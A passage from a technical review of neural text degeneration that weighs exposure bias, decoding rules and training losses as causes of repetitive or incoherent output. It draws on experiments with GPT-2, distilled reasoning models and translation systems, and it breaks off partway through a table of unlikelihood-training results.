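| Beam search, 5 partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Ancestral sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

The figure for greedy decoding is uncertain. The table of results gives 61%, but the caption to the graph of excess error gives over 70%, which is higher than even the table's figure for beam search.

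Decoding rules with more excess error also produced more repetitive text, except for greedy decoding and beam search, whose order was reversed. In one example, given a prompt about an attempt to run a naval blockade, greedy decoding ended up repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans".

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of accumulated error as near-quadratic and the growth of the excess as near-linear. The term "near-quadratic" is easy to misread. If the greedy excess rises in a straight line to 61% at 512 tokens, then doubling a text from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies its accumulated error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth. The measured errors compound, but at 512 tokens GPT-2's accumulated error was about 1.6 times what human prefixes would give, far below the 512 times that the quadratic bound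 allows.

They also argue that perplexity does not capture this growth. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error after human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token. The first correlation is nearly true by definition, because the likelihood loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant.

The 0.40 correlation is more informative, but judging by the paper's notation, it was computed across different text lengths for one model, not across different models. If so, it means that GPT-2's error on its own text does not follow its perplexity on human text as the text gets longer. It doesn't show that a model with better perplexity would accumulate just as much error, which would require comparing several models.

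### An oracle on unfamiliar ground

This oracle, like the one He and colleagues used, was trained with teacher forcing, so a repetitive prefix is as unfamiliar to it as to the model it is used to evaluate. It is far from obvious what the right next-token probabilities are after the fourth sentence about the blockade.

Suppose GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.99 to copying the sentence once more and 0.01 to moving on. The error at that position depends entirely on the standard:

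| Probability of another copy under the standard | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.99, an oracle caught in the same loop | 0 |
| 0.60, an oracle less inclined to copy | 1.2 |
| 0.02, perhaps closer to a human writer | 4.4 |

The accumulated error can therefore be too low if the oracle shares GPT-2's faults, or too high if the two models differ for some harmless reason. Harmless differences are plausible here because GPT-2 learned from web pages in general and the oracle was tuned towards Wikipedia. If GPT-2's continuations drift from an encyclopaedic style to a news style, its predictions may suit the new style but move away from the oracle's. The accumulated error would then rise with no loss of quality. This is an inference, and the published measurements can't show how large the effect is.

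The excess error is also a poor measure of whether a text makes sense. Sampling at temperature 1.2 gave the lowest excess, and Arora and colleagues considered its samples the most coherent of all, but their sample at this temperature has General Grant under arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish". The excess may be low partly because GPT-2 and the oracle both spread their probabilities widely after erratic text, and two widely spread distributions tend to be close together.

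### Does the result clear the training?

The decoding rule doesn't affect ε, because ε depends only on human prefixes. Arora and colleagues therefore conclude that their comparison "rules out the role of modeling and model training in language degeneration". They attribute the better text to reduced exposure bias.

But they never varied the training. All six decoding rules ran on the same weights, so the experiment can show that decoding matters and can't show that training doesn't. The two-letter toy model of He and colleagues, which goes wrong on the second letter only after A, makes a simple counterexample:

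| Prefixes from | Share starting with A | Average error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 50% | 0.20 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0.40 | 100% |
| Ancestral sampling | 90% | 0.36 | 80% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 86% | 0.34 | 72% |

These three rules come out in the same order as they did for GPT-2, with one set of weights and one ε. The decoding rule only determines how often the model's wrong probability after A matters. If training had given the right probability there, the excess would be zero under every rule.

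The conclusion that training plays no role in degeneration also undermines the hypothesis it is meant to support, because exposure bias is an inability that supposedly results from training on human prefixes.

Repetition could also cause the excess error rather than result from it. Suppose greedy decoding starts a loop for some reason other than accumulated error. Every later prefix contains a loop, and wherever GPT-2 and its oracle differ in how strongly they copy, the accumulated error grows until the text ends. The loop would then have caused most of the error. Chiang and Chen aligned their texts at the point where each loop began, and doing the same here would show whether the error rises before the loop or only after it. Arora and colleagues averaged over all texts by position, so their curves don't show which came first.

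### Why the prefix swaps found only 1% or 2%

He et al. found that, with ancestral sampling, a model's error rose by 1% or 2% when it continued its own prefixes. The comparable figure from Arora et al. is 39%, since their 61% and 70% figures are for decoding rules that pick probable text. Neither group ran both measurements on the same model, so the following reconciliation is inference.

Length explains only part of the gap. If the excess grew in a straight line and averaged 39% over 512 tokens, it would be about 15% at the 100th token, but He and colleagues measured between 0% and 1% after prefixes of 100 tokens.

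One possible explanation is the choice of divergence. He et al. used total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed about 0.69. KL divergence can grow without limit when a model gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under the oracle, so a few prefixes where this happens can dominate the average.

A hypothetical model chooses between two tokens. After ordinary prefixes, each token's correct probability is 0.5, but the model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. One in 100 of the prefixes it generates is a loop, after which it assigns copying a probability of 0.999 instead of the correct 0.5.

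| Measure | After human prefixes | After its own prefixes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.104 | 4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0051 | 0.0071 | 41% |
| KL | 0.020 | 0.048 | 134% |

Every row uses the same model. *LLMR* (2024), which uses excess error to study distillation, likewise notes that the percentage can exceed 100 because KL divergence has no upper bound. KL may be preferable for readers concerned with rare, severe errors, but total variation is more representative of the typical token.

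The starting error matters too, because both results are ratios. The small Transformer-XL of He and colleagues misplaced about 30% of the probability even after "human" prefixes, so an extra 0.3 percentage points raised its error by only 1%. For a model that misplaced 3%, the same addition would be a 10% increase in error. Arora and colleagues compared one GPT-2 with a fine-tuned GPT-2, and models that similar may start with a much smaller disagreement.

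Finally, He and colleagues trained their small model on text that the oracle had written, so its training and test data matched. GPT-2 was continuing Wikipedia articles, and a model specialized in Wikipedia scored the results. Some of its 39% may come from the difference in subject and style between its training data and Wikipedia, rather than from who wrote the prefix.

The two studies are compatible if GPT-2's own prefixes do little harm at a typical token, more harm at a few tokens, and more harm as the text gets longer. Running the prefix swap at 500 tokens with both kinds of divergence would test this.

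### Students scored against their teachers

Distillation offers a cleaner standard, because the teacher's probabilities are the student's intended target by design and not a stand-in for human writers.

*MiniLLM* (2023) measured excess error with a GPT-2 student of about 125 million parameters and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to follow instructions from examples written by people. It sampled ten responses to each test prompt. For students trained in the usual ways, on human or teacher responses, the excess error kept growing as the responses got longer. It was much lower for a student trained on its own responses, and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

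*PromptKD* (2024) found a similar pattern. The excess grew with length for most methods, but the three that used the student's own responses had lower excess from early in training, and for one of them it stayed near zero. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in larger models, students of one to two billion parameters that learned to answer questions about images. The gap between their accumulated error on their own prefixes and on prefixes from the data widened as their answers got longer.

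These results are strong evidence that a student can get worse at imitating its teacher as it writes. The measurements still share a weakness with those on GPT-2, because they rely on the teacher's predictions after prefixes that neither it nor any person wrote. They can also miss real failures. In one case from *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the excess error to long worked solutions, a student factorised a number wrongly and chose the wrong answer to a problem about divisors. If the teacher would reach the same answer from the wrong factors, the two models agree at every token after the mistake, and the mistake barely affects the measure.

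A harder question is what the excess measures a consequence of. Training on the student's own text lowers it, which is what the exposure bias hypothesis predicts, but these methods usually change the loss as well. Other studies lowered the excess while the student still trained only on prefixes written by someone else:

- *DistillLens* trained the student's middle layers, as well as its final output, to match the teacher's. The excess error was well below that of standard distillation.
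- *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) splits a student's total error on its own text into its error on teacher prefixes and the extra error that its own prefixes add. It compares soft labels, the teacher's full probabilities, with hard labels, the single token the teacher wrote. Hard labels gave a worse fit on teacher prefixes but reduced the extra error by more than enough to compensate.

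So the excess error depends on more than the source of the training prefixes. A student that learns better or different probabilities can also write prefixes that it handles better. This fits Schmidt's view that exposure bias is partly ordinary failure to generalise. It also means that a large excess error isn't enough to show that teacher forcing is the cause.

Theoretical claims in this literature are sometimes stronger than the arguments support. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) presents a theorem that the total variation distance between whole texts written by the student and the teacher grows, in the worst case, with the square of the length L. But that distance is at most Lε, where ε is the average total variation distance per token on prefixes written by the teacher, because it depends only on whether the two texts diverge. The second factor of L in the quadratic bound comes from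 a cost that keeps accumulating after they diverge.

### Drift without an oracle

Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, avoided the need for an oracle by comparing generated sequences with what really happened. They trained their model on the stream of orders, cancellations and trades in Google shares. It has 78.5 million parameters and is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the past, rather than a Transformer.

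The model continued each of 4,096 stretches of real market activity with 500 messages of 26 tokens each, using top-k sampling. At each position, Bismuth and colleagues compared the distribution of tokens across the generated sequences with the distribution across the real ones. The divergence in the last 25 messages was 3.1 times that in the first 25. When they compared real sequences with other real sequences, the divergence stayed flat, so the growth isn't an artefact of the estimate.

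This is good evidence that the model's output drifts from reality over far more tokens than the GPT-2 experiments covered, but weaker evidence that its predictions get worse, because output can drift this way without exposure bias. For example, if a price moves up or down one step at a time with equal probability, and a model gives a rise a 51% chance, the model's error is the same at every step, whatever the prefix. But after 500 steps, its average price is 10 steps too high, and its distribution of prices has moved away from the real one.

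Bismuth and colleagues then trained the model further as the generator in a GAN, and the growth fell from 3.1-fold to 2.3-fold. Additional ordinary training with the same amount of computing power made no significant difference. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the prefixes, because the GAN training also changed the loss.

Growth rates can mislead. One variant, which used a different optimisation method, slowed the accumulation even more, but its divergence started 75% higher. By the end of the 500 messages, its total was about the same as the original model's. The excess error can mislead in the same way, since a student can lower this percentage by doing worse on human prefixes.

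### Noise from the optimiser

How fast errors grow also depends on randomness in training. Models normally learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, so every update is noisy. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that this noise hardly affects the error on the next step but can greatly change the results over many steps.

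In their main tests, Block and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert controlling a simulated walking robot for 1,000 steps. In the middle of training, a Transformer's average reward was 0.84 on a scale where the expert scores about 1, and the reward swung across a range of 0.56. When they used a running average of the weights from successive updates instead of the latest weights, the average reward rose to 0.98 and the range shrank to 0.10, although the final loss on single steps was 0.013 either way. The swings persisted even with unlimited fresh training data.

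The robot's network learned only from states the expert had visited, which is equivalent to teacher forcing. Two sets of weights could therefore have the same training prefixes and nearly the same loss but accumulate very different errors. Averaging the weights removed much of the problem without changing the training prefixes.

Block and colleagues also ran a smaller study on language. They trained 270-million-parameter Transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, and used greedy decoding to continue a story about a boy, a dog and a ball. They compared 23 versions of one model, each one training update after the last. In the first nine continuations, the boy and the dog fought over the ball. In the next two they shared it, in the next two a frog returned it from a pit, and the last ten again described a fight.

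All these continuations are acceptable stories, so their differences show sensitivity to small changes in the weights, not a growing number of mistakes. Block and colleagues measured how much the versions' texts disagreed, not how good they were. The finding still matters for GPT-2 because Arora and colleagues measured only one set of weights, and their excess errors of 25% to 70% might have been noticeably different a few updates earlier or later. Checking this would require several neighbouring versions of the same model.

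## Changing the decoding rule while the model stays the same

Researchers can change the decoding rule without changing the model's weights, because the rule is applied only after training. Chiang and Chen found that GPT-2 looped in 93% of texts with greedy decoding and in fewer than 1% with the sampling rules. Researchers who blame the decoding rule take such contrasts to mean that GPT-2's probabilities are good enough and that the problem is always choosing the most probable token.

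### Eight decoding settings on one GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of decoding rules, using the 762-million-parameter GPT-2. They gave the model up to 40 tokens from the opening paragraph of WebText documents held out of its training, and let it write up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding setting. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row.

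| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
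| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

HUSE combines quality and variety in one score, based on how well a classifier distinguishes human passages from generated ones. The classifier uses each passage's probability under the model and 20 people's ratings of how typical it seemed. A score near 1 means that the classifier can hardly distinguish the two. Truncated rules give most tokens a probability of zero, which would have pushed their scores almost to zero, so Holtzman and colleagues blended in a tenth of the full distribution. The 0.97 for nucleus sampling is the score of that blend.

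Part of beam search's advantage over greedy decoding may come from producing shorter texts, since its output gets shorter as the beam widens. With a beam of 64 or more, it usually ended the text right after the prompt.

Judging by the perplexities, a more thorough search would probably not have found better text. GPT-2 already gives beam-search text a far higher probability per token than human text, so searching harder would lead further away from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that larger models trained on the same word-by-word loss would change this.

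The incoherence under ancestral sampling is stronger evidence against GPT-2's probabilities than the loops are. A perfect model's samples would follow the same distribution as human text and so have the same average perplexity. GPT-2's samples average 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so its probabilities must be wrong somewhere. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the error to the tail, the tens of thousands of rare tokens that together receive too much probability. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 discards at most 5% of the probability at each step, but over 200 tokens ancestral sampling could draw from that 5% about ten times. They describe the model as "confusing itself" with such tokens. This explanation is close to the exposure bias hypothesis, but it concerns drift, not loops.

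In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical reason why truncation helps. They prove that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. On this account, nucleus sampling works by compensating for a fault in the model, so its success does not rule out training as a cause of the failures.

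### A perfect model that loops

Loops are different, because a perfect model can produce them. Take again the process that writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, whatever came before, and a model that has learned these numbers exactly. In human text from this process, a run of As lasts 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 tokens on average. Even the longest run in 200 tokens would typically be only about nine. The same model behaves very differently under different rules:

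| Decoding rule | Chance of A at each step | Average run of As |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 60% | 2.5 tokens |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 60% | 2.5 tokens |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 3.3 tokens |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 8.6 tokens |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.5 | 100% | Endless |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | Endless |

The model's predictions are correct after every prefix, even one of a thousand As, so a loop alone is not evidence that training went wrong or that the model predicts worse after text it generated itself.

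The most probable text can be very unlike typical text. If people wrote texts of 100 tokens, with each token independently having a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B, the single most probable text would be 100 As. Any particular text with 60 As and 40 Bs would be about 11 million times less probable. But there are about 10²⁸ such texts, so people would write one of them roughly 8% of the time and almost never write 100 As.

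The example differs from English because its prefix has no effect on the next token, so the same token is the most probable at every step. A person who has just written the same sentence three times will usually write something else, and a perfect model of English would reflect that. Greedy decoding loops on whole sentences only if the model keeps giving the highest probability to another copy. GPT-2 does this, but the example cannot show whether a perfect model of English would.

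### When the most probable output is a bad one

Translation gives a clearer test because the source sentence determines what the output should mean. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a program that finds a model's most probable translation exactly. Adding a token to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

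In a test of exact search on 2,169 English sentences, a Transformer's most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of them. The BLEU score was 30.3 with a beam of 10 and 2.1 with exact search, so beam search translated well only because it failed to find the model's most probable output. The most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Three other networks, including a recurrent one, had the same problem on 26% to 48% of the sentences.

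Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they say doesn't account for whether a translation conveys the whole source sentence. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the search. They trained models for six translation directions with the likelihood loss and drew 1,000 ancestral samples for each source sentence. The samples were reasonably close to human translations in length, word choice and word order, while beam search output differed more and was usually too short. The 1,000 samples included an empty translation for at most a third of the sentences, and then only about once. An empty translation can still be the most probable output, because the rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of reasonable translations.

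Single samples were not better translations than beam search output, however, and scored up to 14.4 METEOR points lower. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 samples and keeps the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them. Over the six directions, it averaged 28.8 on the test sets, against 28.6 for beam search. On average, it scored higher than beam search where training data were scarce (26.0 against 24.3) and lower where they were plentiful (34.4 against 37.1). The models had evidently learned a good deal from the likelihood loss that is not used when decoding searches only for the most probable output.

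Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) explain in *MAP's not dead yet* how a perfectly trained model could still give a bad output the highest probability. Suppose a short sentence has 20 good translations, all equally common, and some training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. The bad outputs become the most probable only if they make up more than a third of the examples. If a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally common good abstracts, and there are again 10 bad outputs, a share above 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. So if one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model must rank a bad abstract first, although sampling from it would produce a bad one only once in a trillion attempts.

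Varied noise harms sampling more than it harms a search for the most probable text, which is vulnerable instead to a few bad outputs that keep recurring. If people misspell each word of a 100-word story with probability 1/10, the most probable story has no mistakes, while a sampled story has ten on average. Only about one sampled story in 38,000 would have none (the paper mistakenly gives the probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰).

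Yoshida and colleagues then found the exact most probable output of several larger models. It was empty for 28.7% of the prompts given to a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on short stories, and for 70.7% of those given to LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The rates were much lower for two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, at 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt usually called for a single fact. This fits the argument, since such prompts have few good answers.

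When Yoshida and colleagues required an output of a fixed length, the most probable translation or story continuation was nearly always fluent. This is encouraging for search, but they stopped at 12 tokens because longer searches took too much computation. GPT-2 often loops on sentences longer than that, and the test could not have detected those loops. Yoshida and colleagues also say that today's models have not fitted their data perfectly.

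### The same rule on different models

Pipis and colleagues found that some models loop much more often than others under greedy decoding, which suggests that greedy decoding alone doesn't cause loops. In December 2025 they gave open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, and drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times.

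| Model | Size (parameters) | Looping responses, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, distilled from QwQ | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, distilled from QwQ | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

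A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues name errors in learning as a key cause of looping. Looping also fell as model size increased, which is some evidence against Holtzman and colleagues' expectation that scale alone would not help, though even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen looped in more than a third of its responses.

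Raising the temperature made loops rarer in every model, but the students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, often because they found the answer and then kept repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Pipis and colleagues used their artificial walks to work out how a learning error becomes a loop. From the start, a walk reaches a hub with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. The true probabilities are 0.7 for moving on and 0.3 for returning to the start, so greedy decoding with them would go straight to the goal.

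A model that cannot work out which path is right minimises its loss by dividing the 0.7 equally among the paths, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding goes back and forth between start and hub, and a Transformer of about 85 million parameters reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests. When the training walks also explored some wrong paths, the model reached the goal in about 72% of tests at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

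In the example with A and B, the rule causes the loop, which occurs even with the true probabilities, but here the rule fails only with the learned ones. The learning error is already present the first time the model reaches the hub, after a kind of prefix that was common in training. It is therefore an ordinary failure to learn, and exposure bias is not needed to explain it.

In a second version of the task, each walk followed one of the five paths at random, started again whenever it reached a dead end, and stopped at the goal. The trained model gave the paths only slightly different probabilities at the hub, but the same paths remained more probable on later visits. Greedy decoding took its most frequent path 11.84 times on average and found the goal in 44% of tests. Sampling at positive temperatures found the goal in about 99%.

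Pipis and colleagues found that the model did not return to a path only because it was copying its own earlier choice, as exposure bias might suggest. The second most probable move, which greedy decoding never makes, was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, against roughly 20% by chance. The decoding rule is also partly responsible in this version, because a perfect learner would give five equally good paths the same probability, and greedy decoding would loop if it always broke the tie the same way.

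### How truncation can close the exit

Sampling can still produce loops, and truncation can make them permanent. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) examines loops that have already begun. Suppose that a 20-token sentence has repeated several times and that each of its tokens now has probability 0.99. Ancestral sampling will write the whole sentence again with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and ten more times with probability 0.13. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, each of these tokens fills the nucleus by itself, so every alternative has probability zero and the sentence will repeat for as long as its tokens' probabilities stay above 0.9. Chen and Wang call such a loop locked.

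To see how often this happens, they repeated Wikipedia sentences and hand-written snippets such as list items and code up to 200 times, and recorded the next-token probabilities of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, while none were under ancestral sampling. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 repetitions in the quickest model and after 71 in the slowest. Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is enough.

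A loop can also last without being locked. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Of 360 outputs from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 59 looped until they reached the limit under the developer's recommended settings. Without truncation, at the same temperature of 0.6, 53 still did. At temperature 1 the number fell to 24. Most of the difference came from temperature. The lock is therefore an extreme case of a more general problem, in which leaving the loop becomes very improbable.

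Other rules penalize repetition directly. DRY, which many people use when they run models on their own computers, sharply lowers a token's score if it would extend a word-for-word match with earlier text. But it starts counting again at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so it misses loops full of those marks. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped until they reached the length limit under default settings, and 150 did with DRY. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, and no loop reached the limit.

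These penalties can also suppress legitimate repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse expressions. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the completion rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. A strong enough penalty can end loops in almost any model, so its success is poor evidence about what caused them.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) gives an idea of how common degenerate text still is. Kwon and Zou generated 256,000 texts with 16 open models from neutral openings such as "Actually,", using temperature 1.0, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and a limit of 4,096 tokens. They called a text degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least 10 characters five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text.

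By that definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate. Every model used the same decoding rule, but the rate was 1.9% for the DeepSeek family and 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of degenerate cases, the repetition continued to the token limit, as one would expect from locked loops, though Kwon and Zou did not test for locking.

The rates are not directly comparable with the 0.36% that Holtzman and colleagues found for nucleus sampling in GPT-2, because GPT-2's passages stopped after 200 tokens, or very roughly 1,000 characters. Repetition began on average 2,972 characters into a DeepSeek text and 6,922 into one from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models. Kwon and Zou also left out the special formatting that normally marks a conversation. Chat-tuned models may loop more without it, so everyday users probably see lower rates.

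### Does randomness keep the text familiar?

Supporters of the exposure bias hypothesis can accept nearly all of this and explain it differently. They can argue that greedy decoding leads the model to prefixes unlike any in its training data, and that sampling might help by keeping prefixes closer to human text, where the model's predictions are reliable. Arora and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since excess error was 25% to 49% under the sampling rules and 61% or more under greedy decoding and beam search.

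Eikema and Aziz blame the decoding rule, but they agree that searching for the most probable translation moves the output away from the training data and so makes exposure bias worse. The dispute is therefore about whether the model's predictions remain correct after the unusual prefixes this search produces. If they do, as in the example with A and B, the decoding rule is at fault. If they deteriorate because training never covered such prefixes, exposure bias is at fault as well.

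The evidence from human prefixes favours the decoding explanation, or at least an ordinary learning error. Welleck and colleagues found that even when every prefix is human-written, a model's most probable next tokens repeat recent words more than human text does. Greedy decoding can build on that tendency from the first token it generates. Randomness also cannot reduce looping only by keeping prefixes familiar to the model, because ancestral sampling, the most random rule that Holtzman and colleagues compared, produced the fewest loops but also the least predictable text.

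An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping greedy decoding fixed and changing the source of the probabilities. It needs an artificial language whose rules give the correct next-token probabilities after any prefix, however odd. Researchers would train a model on text from that language by teacher forcing and then decode greedily in three ways:

| Probabilities that greedy decoding uses | If the rule is at fault | If the model learned badly in general | If exposure bias is at fault |
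|---|---|---|---|
| The model's, throughout | Loops | Loops | Loops |
| The correct ones, throughout | Loops | No loops | No loops |
| The model's after familiar prefixes, the correct ones after unfamiliar prefixes | Loops | Loops start, then may break off | No loops |

Only the last row distinguishes exposure bias from a general learning error. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a familiar prefix, for example one whose probability in the language is above some minimum.

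Pipis and colleagues' task with the hub nearly supplies the first two rows. Greedy decoding looped with the model's probabilities and would not have looped with the correct ones, so in that case the decoding rule alone was not enough to cause looping. The second row can't be filled in for GPT-2, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for English. A much stronger model could stand in for them, as QwQ did for its students. But QwQ also learned to write partly by teacher forcing, and the 4% of its responses that looped could have any of the three causes.

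## Changing the loss, and training on the model's own text

Researchers can also keep greedy decoding and change the training, by replacing either the loss or the prefixes the model learns from. If the loss causes the loops, a better loss should reduce them even when humans wrote every training prefix. If exposure bias causes them, training on the model's own prefixes should reduce them even when the loss stays the same. Most remedies change both, so when one works, it is hard to tell which change helped.

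### Penalising repeats after human prefixes

Welleck and colleagues argue against the likelihood loss partly because, even after human-written prefixes, their model's top choice repeated a recent word 62% of the time, compared with 49% for people.

The comparison is uneven because the human word behaves like a random draw from the true distribution and the top choice does not. Suppose at every position one recent word has probability 0.49 and 51 new words have probability 0.01 each. People would repeat the recent word 49% of the time, but a perfect model's top choice would repeat it every time.

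An appendix to the same paper makes a fairer comparison by also drawing the next token from the 50 most probable candidates. On the test set, the top choice repeated a recent token 62.7% of the time. Sampling lowered this to 51.1%, close to the 48.7% in human text. It also raised the number of different tokens from 11,800 to 16,100, while human text had 19,800. So most of the gap in repetition comes from always taking the top choice, and the model's probabilities of repeating a token were not far off. The top choice's tendency to repeat still matters for loops, because greedy decoding uses only that choice.

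Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the likelihood loss at each position:

loss = −log p(true next token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over negative candidates c, the tokens that the model should make less probable, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the token-level version, the candidates are all the tokens already in the prefix except the true next token. Suppose the human text is "I took a long walk and then I took a nap", and the model gives "nap" a probability of 0.1, "long" 0.3, "walk" 0.2, and the other earlier words almost none. The likelihood term is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. With α = 1, the penalty is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8, or 0.58. If the model gave an earlier word a probability of 0.99, the penalty for that word alone would be 4.6.

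Welleck and colleagues trained their 16-layer Transformer with this loss, still entirely on human prefixes. In its greedy continuations, the share of four-word sequences that repeated an earlier one in the same continuation fell from 44.2% to 28.3%, while perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.91. Changing only the loss therefore removed about a third of the repetition. Most of the excess repetition remained, since the share in human text was 0.6%.

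The new loss is biased against repetition, so the improvement does not prove that the likelihood loss had taught the model to repeat too much. Suppose that after some prefix people write a recent word A half the time and a new word B half the time. The penalty applies only when the human text continues with B, since A is then a negative candidate. If q is the model's probability for A and α = 1, the average loss is −0.5 log q − log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/3. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would repeat A a third of the time instead of half. Consistent with this, the model trained with token-level unlikelihood repeated a recent token 44.0% of the time when sampling from the 50 most probable tokens, less often than people do.

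Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, got much further while keeping the human prefixes. They rewrote the likelihood loss as a comparison between the model's raw score s for the true next token and its scores for all other tokens:

likelihood loss = log(1 + Σ exp(s(other) − s(true)))

Their contrastive token loss has the same form, but its sum covers only the previous 60 tokens, excluding any that match the true next token. It is added to the likelihood loss during training, so both losses penalize the model for giving recent tokens high scores. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 with several losses and had each version continue 50-token human-written prompts by greedy decoding.

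| Training of GPT-2 | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 50.9% | 18.0 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.9 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 18.9 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – |

GPT-2 can therefore nearly stop repeating itself without ever training on its own output. However, perplexity on texts of 50 tokens rose from 26 to 64, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the lengths of the training and test texts. Judges who compared the output with human text preferred the human version in 67% of pairs and the model's in 27%. One continuation about a man who married around 752 wrongly has Henry VIII granting a permission in 758.

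The contrastive loss trains the model to score the true next token above each of the last 60 tokens, so it would suppress repeats whether they came from the likelihood loss, the network or unfamiliar prefixes. Its success is therefore evidence against only one strong form of the exposure bias hypothesis, that a model must be trained on its own text before it can stop looping.

### Penalising repeats in the model's own text

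Welleck and colleagues recognised that their token-level penalty acts only on human prefixes, and that generated text differs from these. They therefore added a sequence-level version:

1. Give the model 50 tokens of human text and let it write 100 more by greedy decoding.
2. Mark every generated token that belongs to a four-token sequence already present earlier in the text.
3. Adjust the model to lower the probability of each marked token, using the loss −log(1 − p).
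4. Alternate at random, half and half, between these updates and ordinary ones on human text.

They applied this for 1,500 updates, either to the ordinary model or to the one already trained with the token-level penalty.

| Penalty added to the likelihood loss | Prefixes it acts on | Repeats, greedy decoding | Repeats, beam of 10 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
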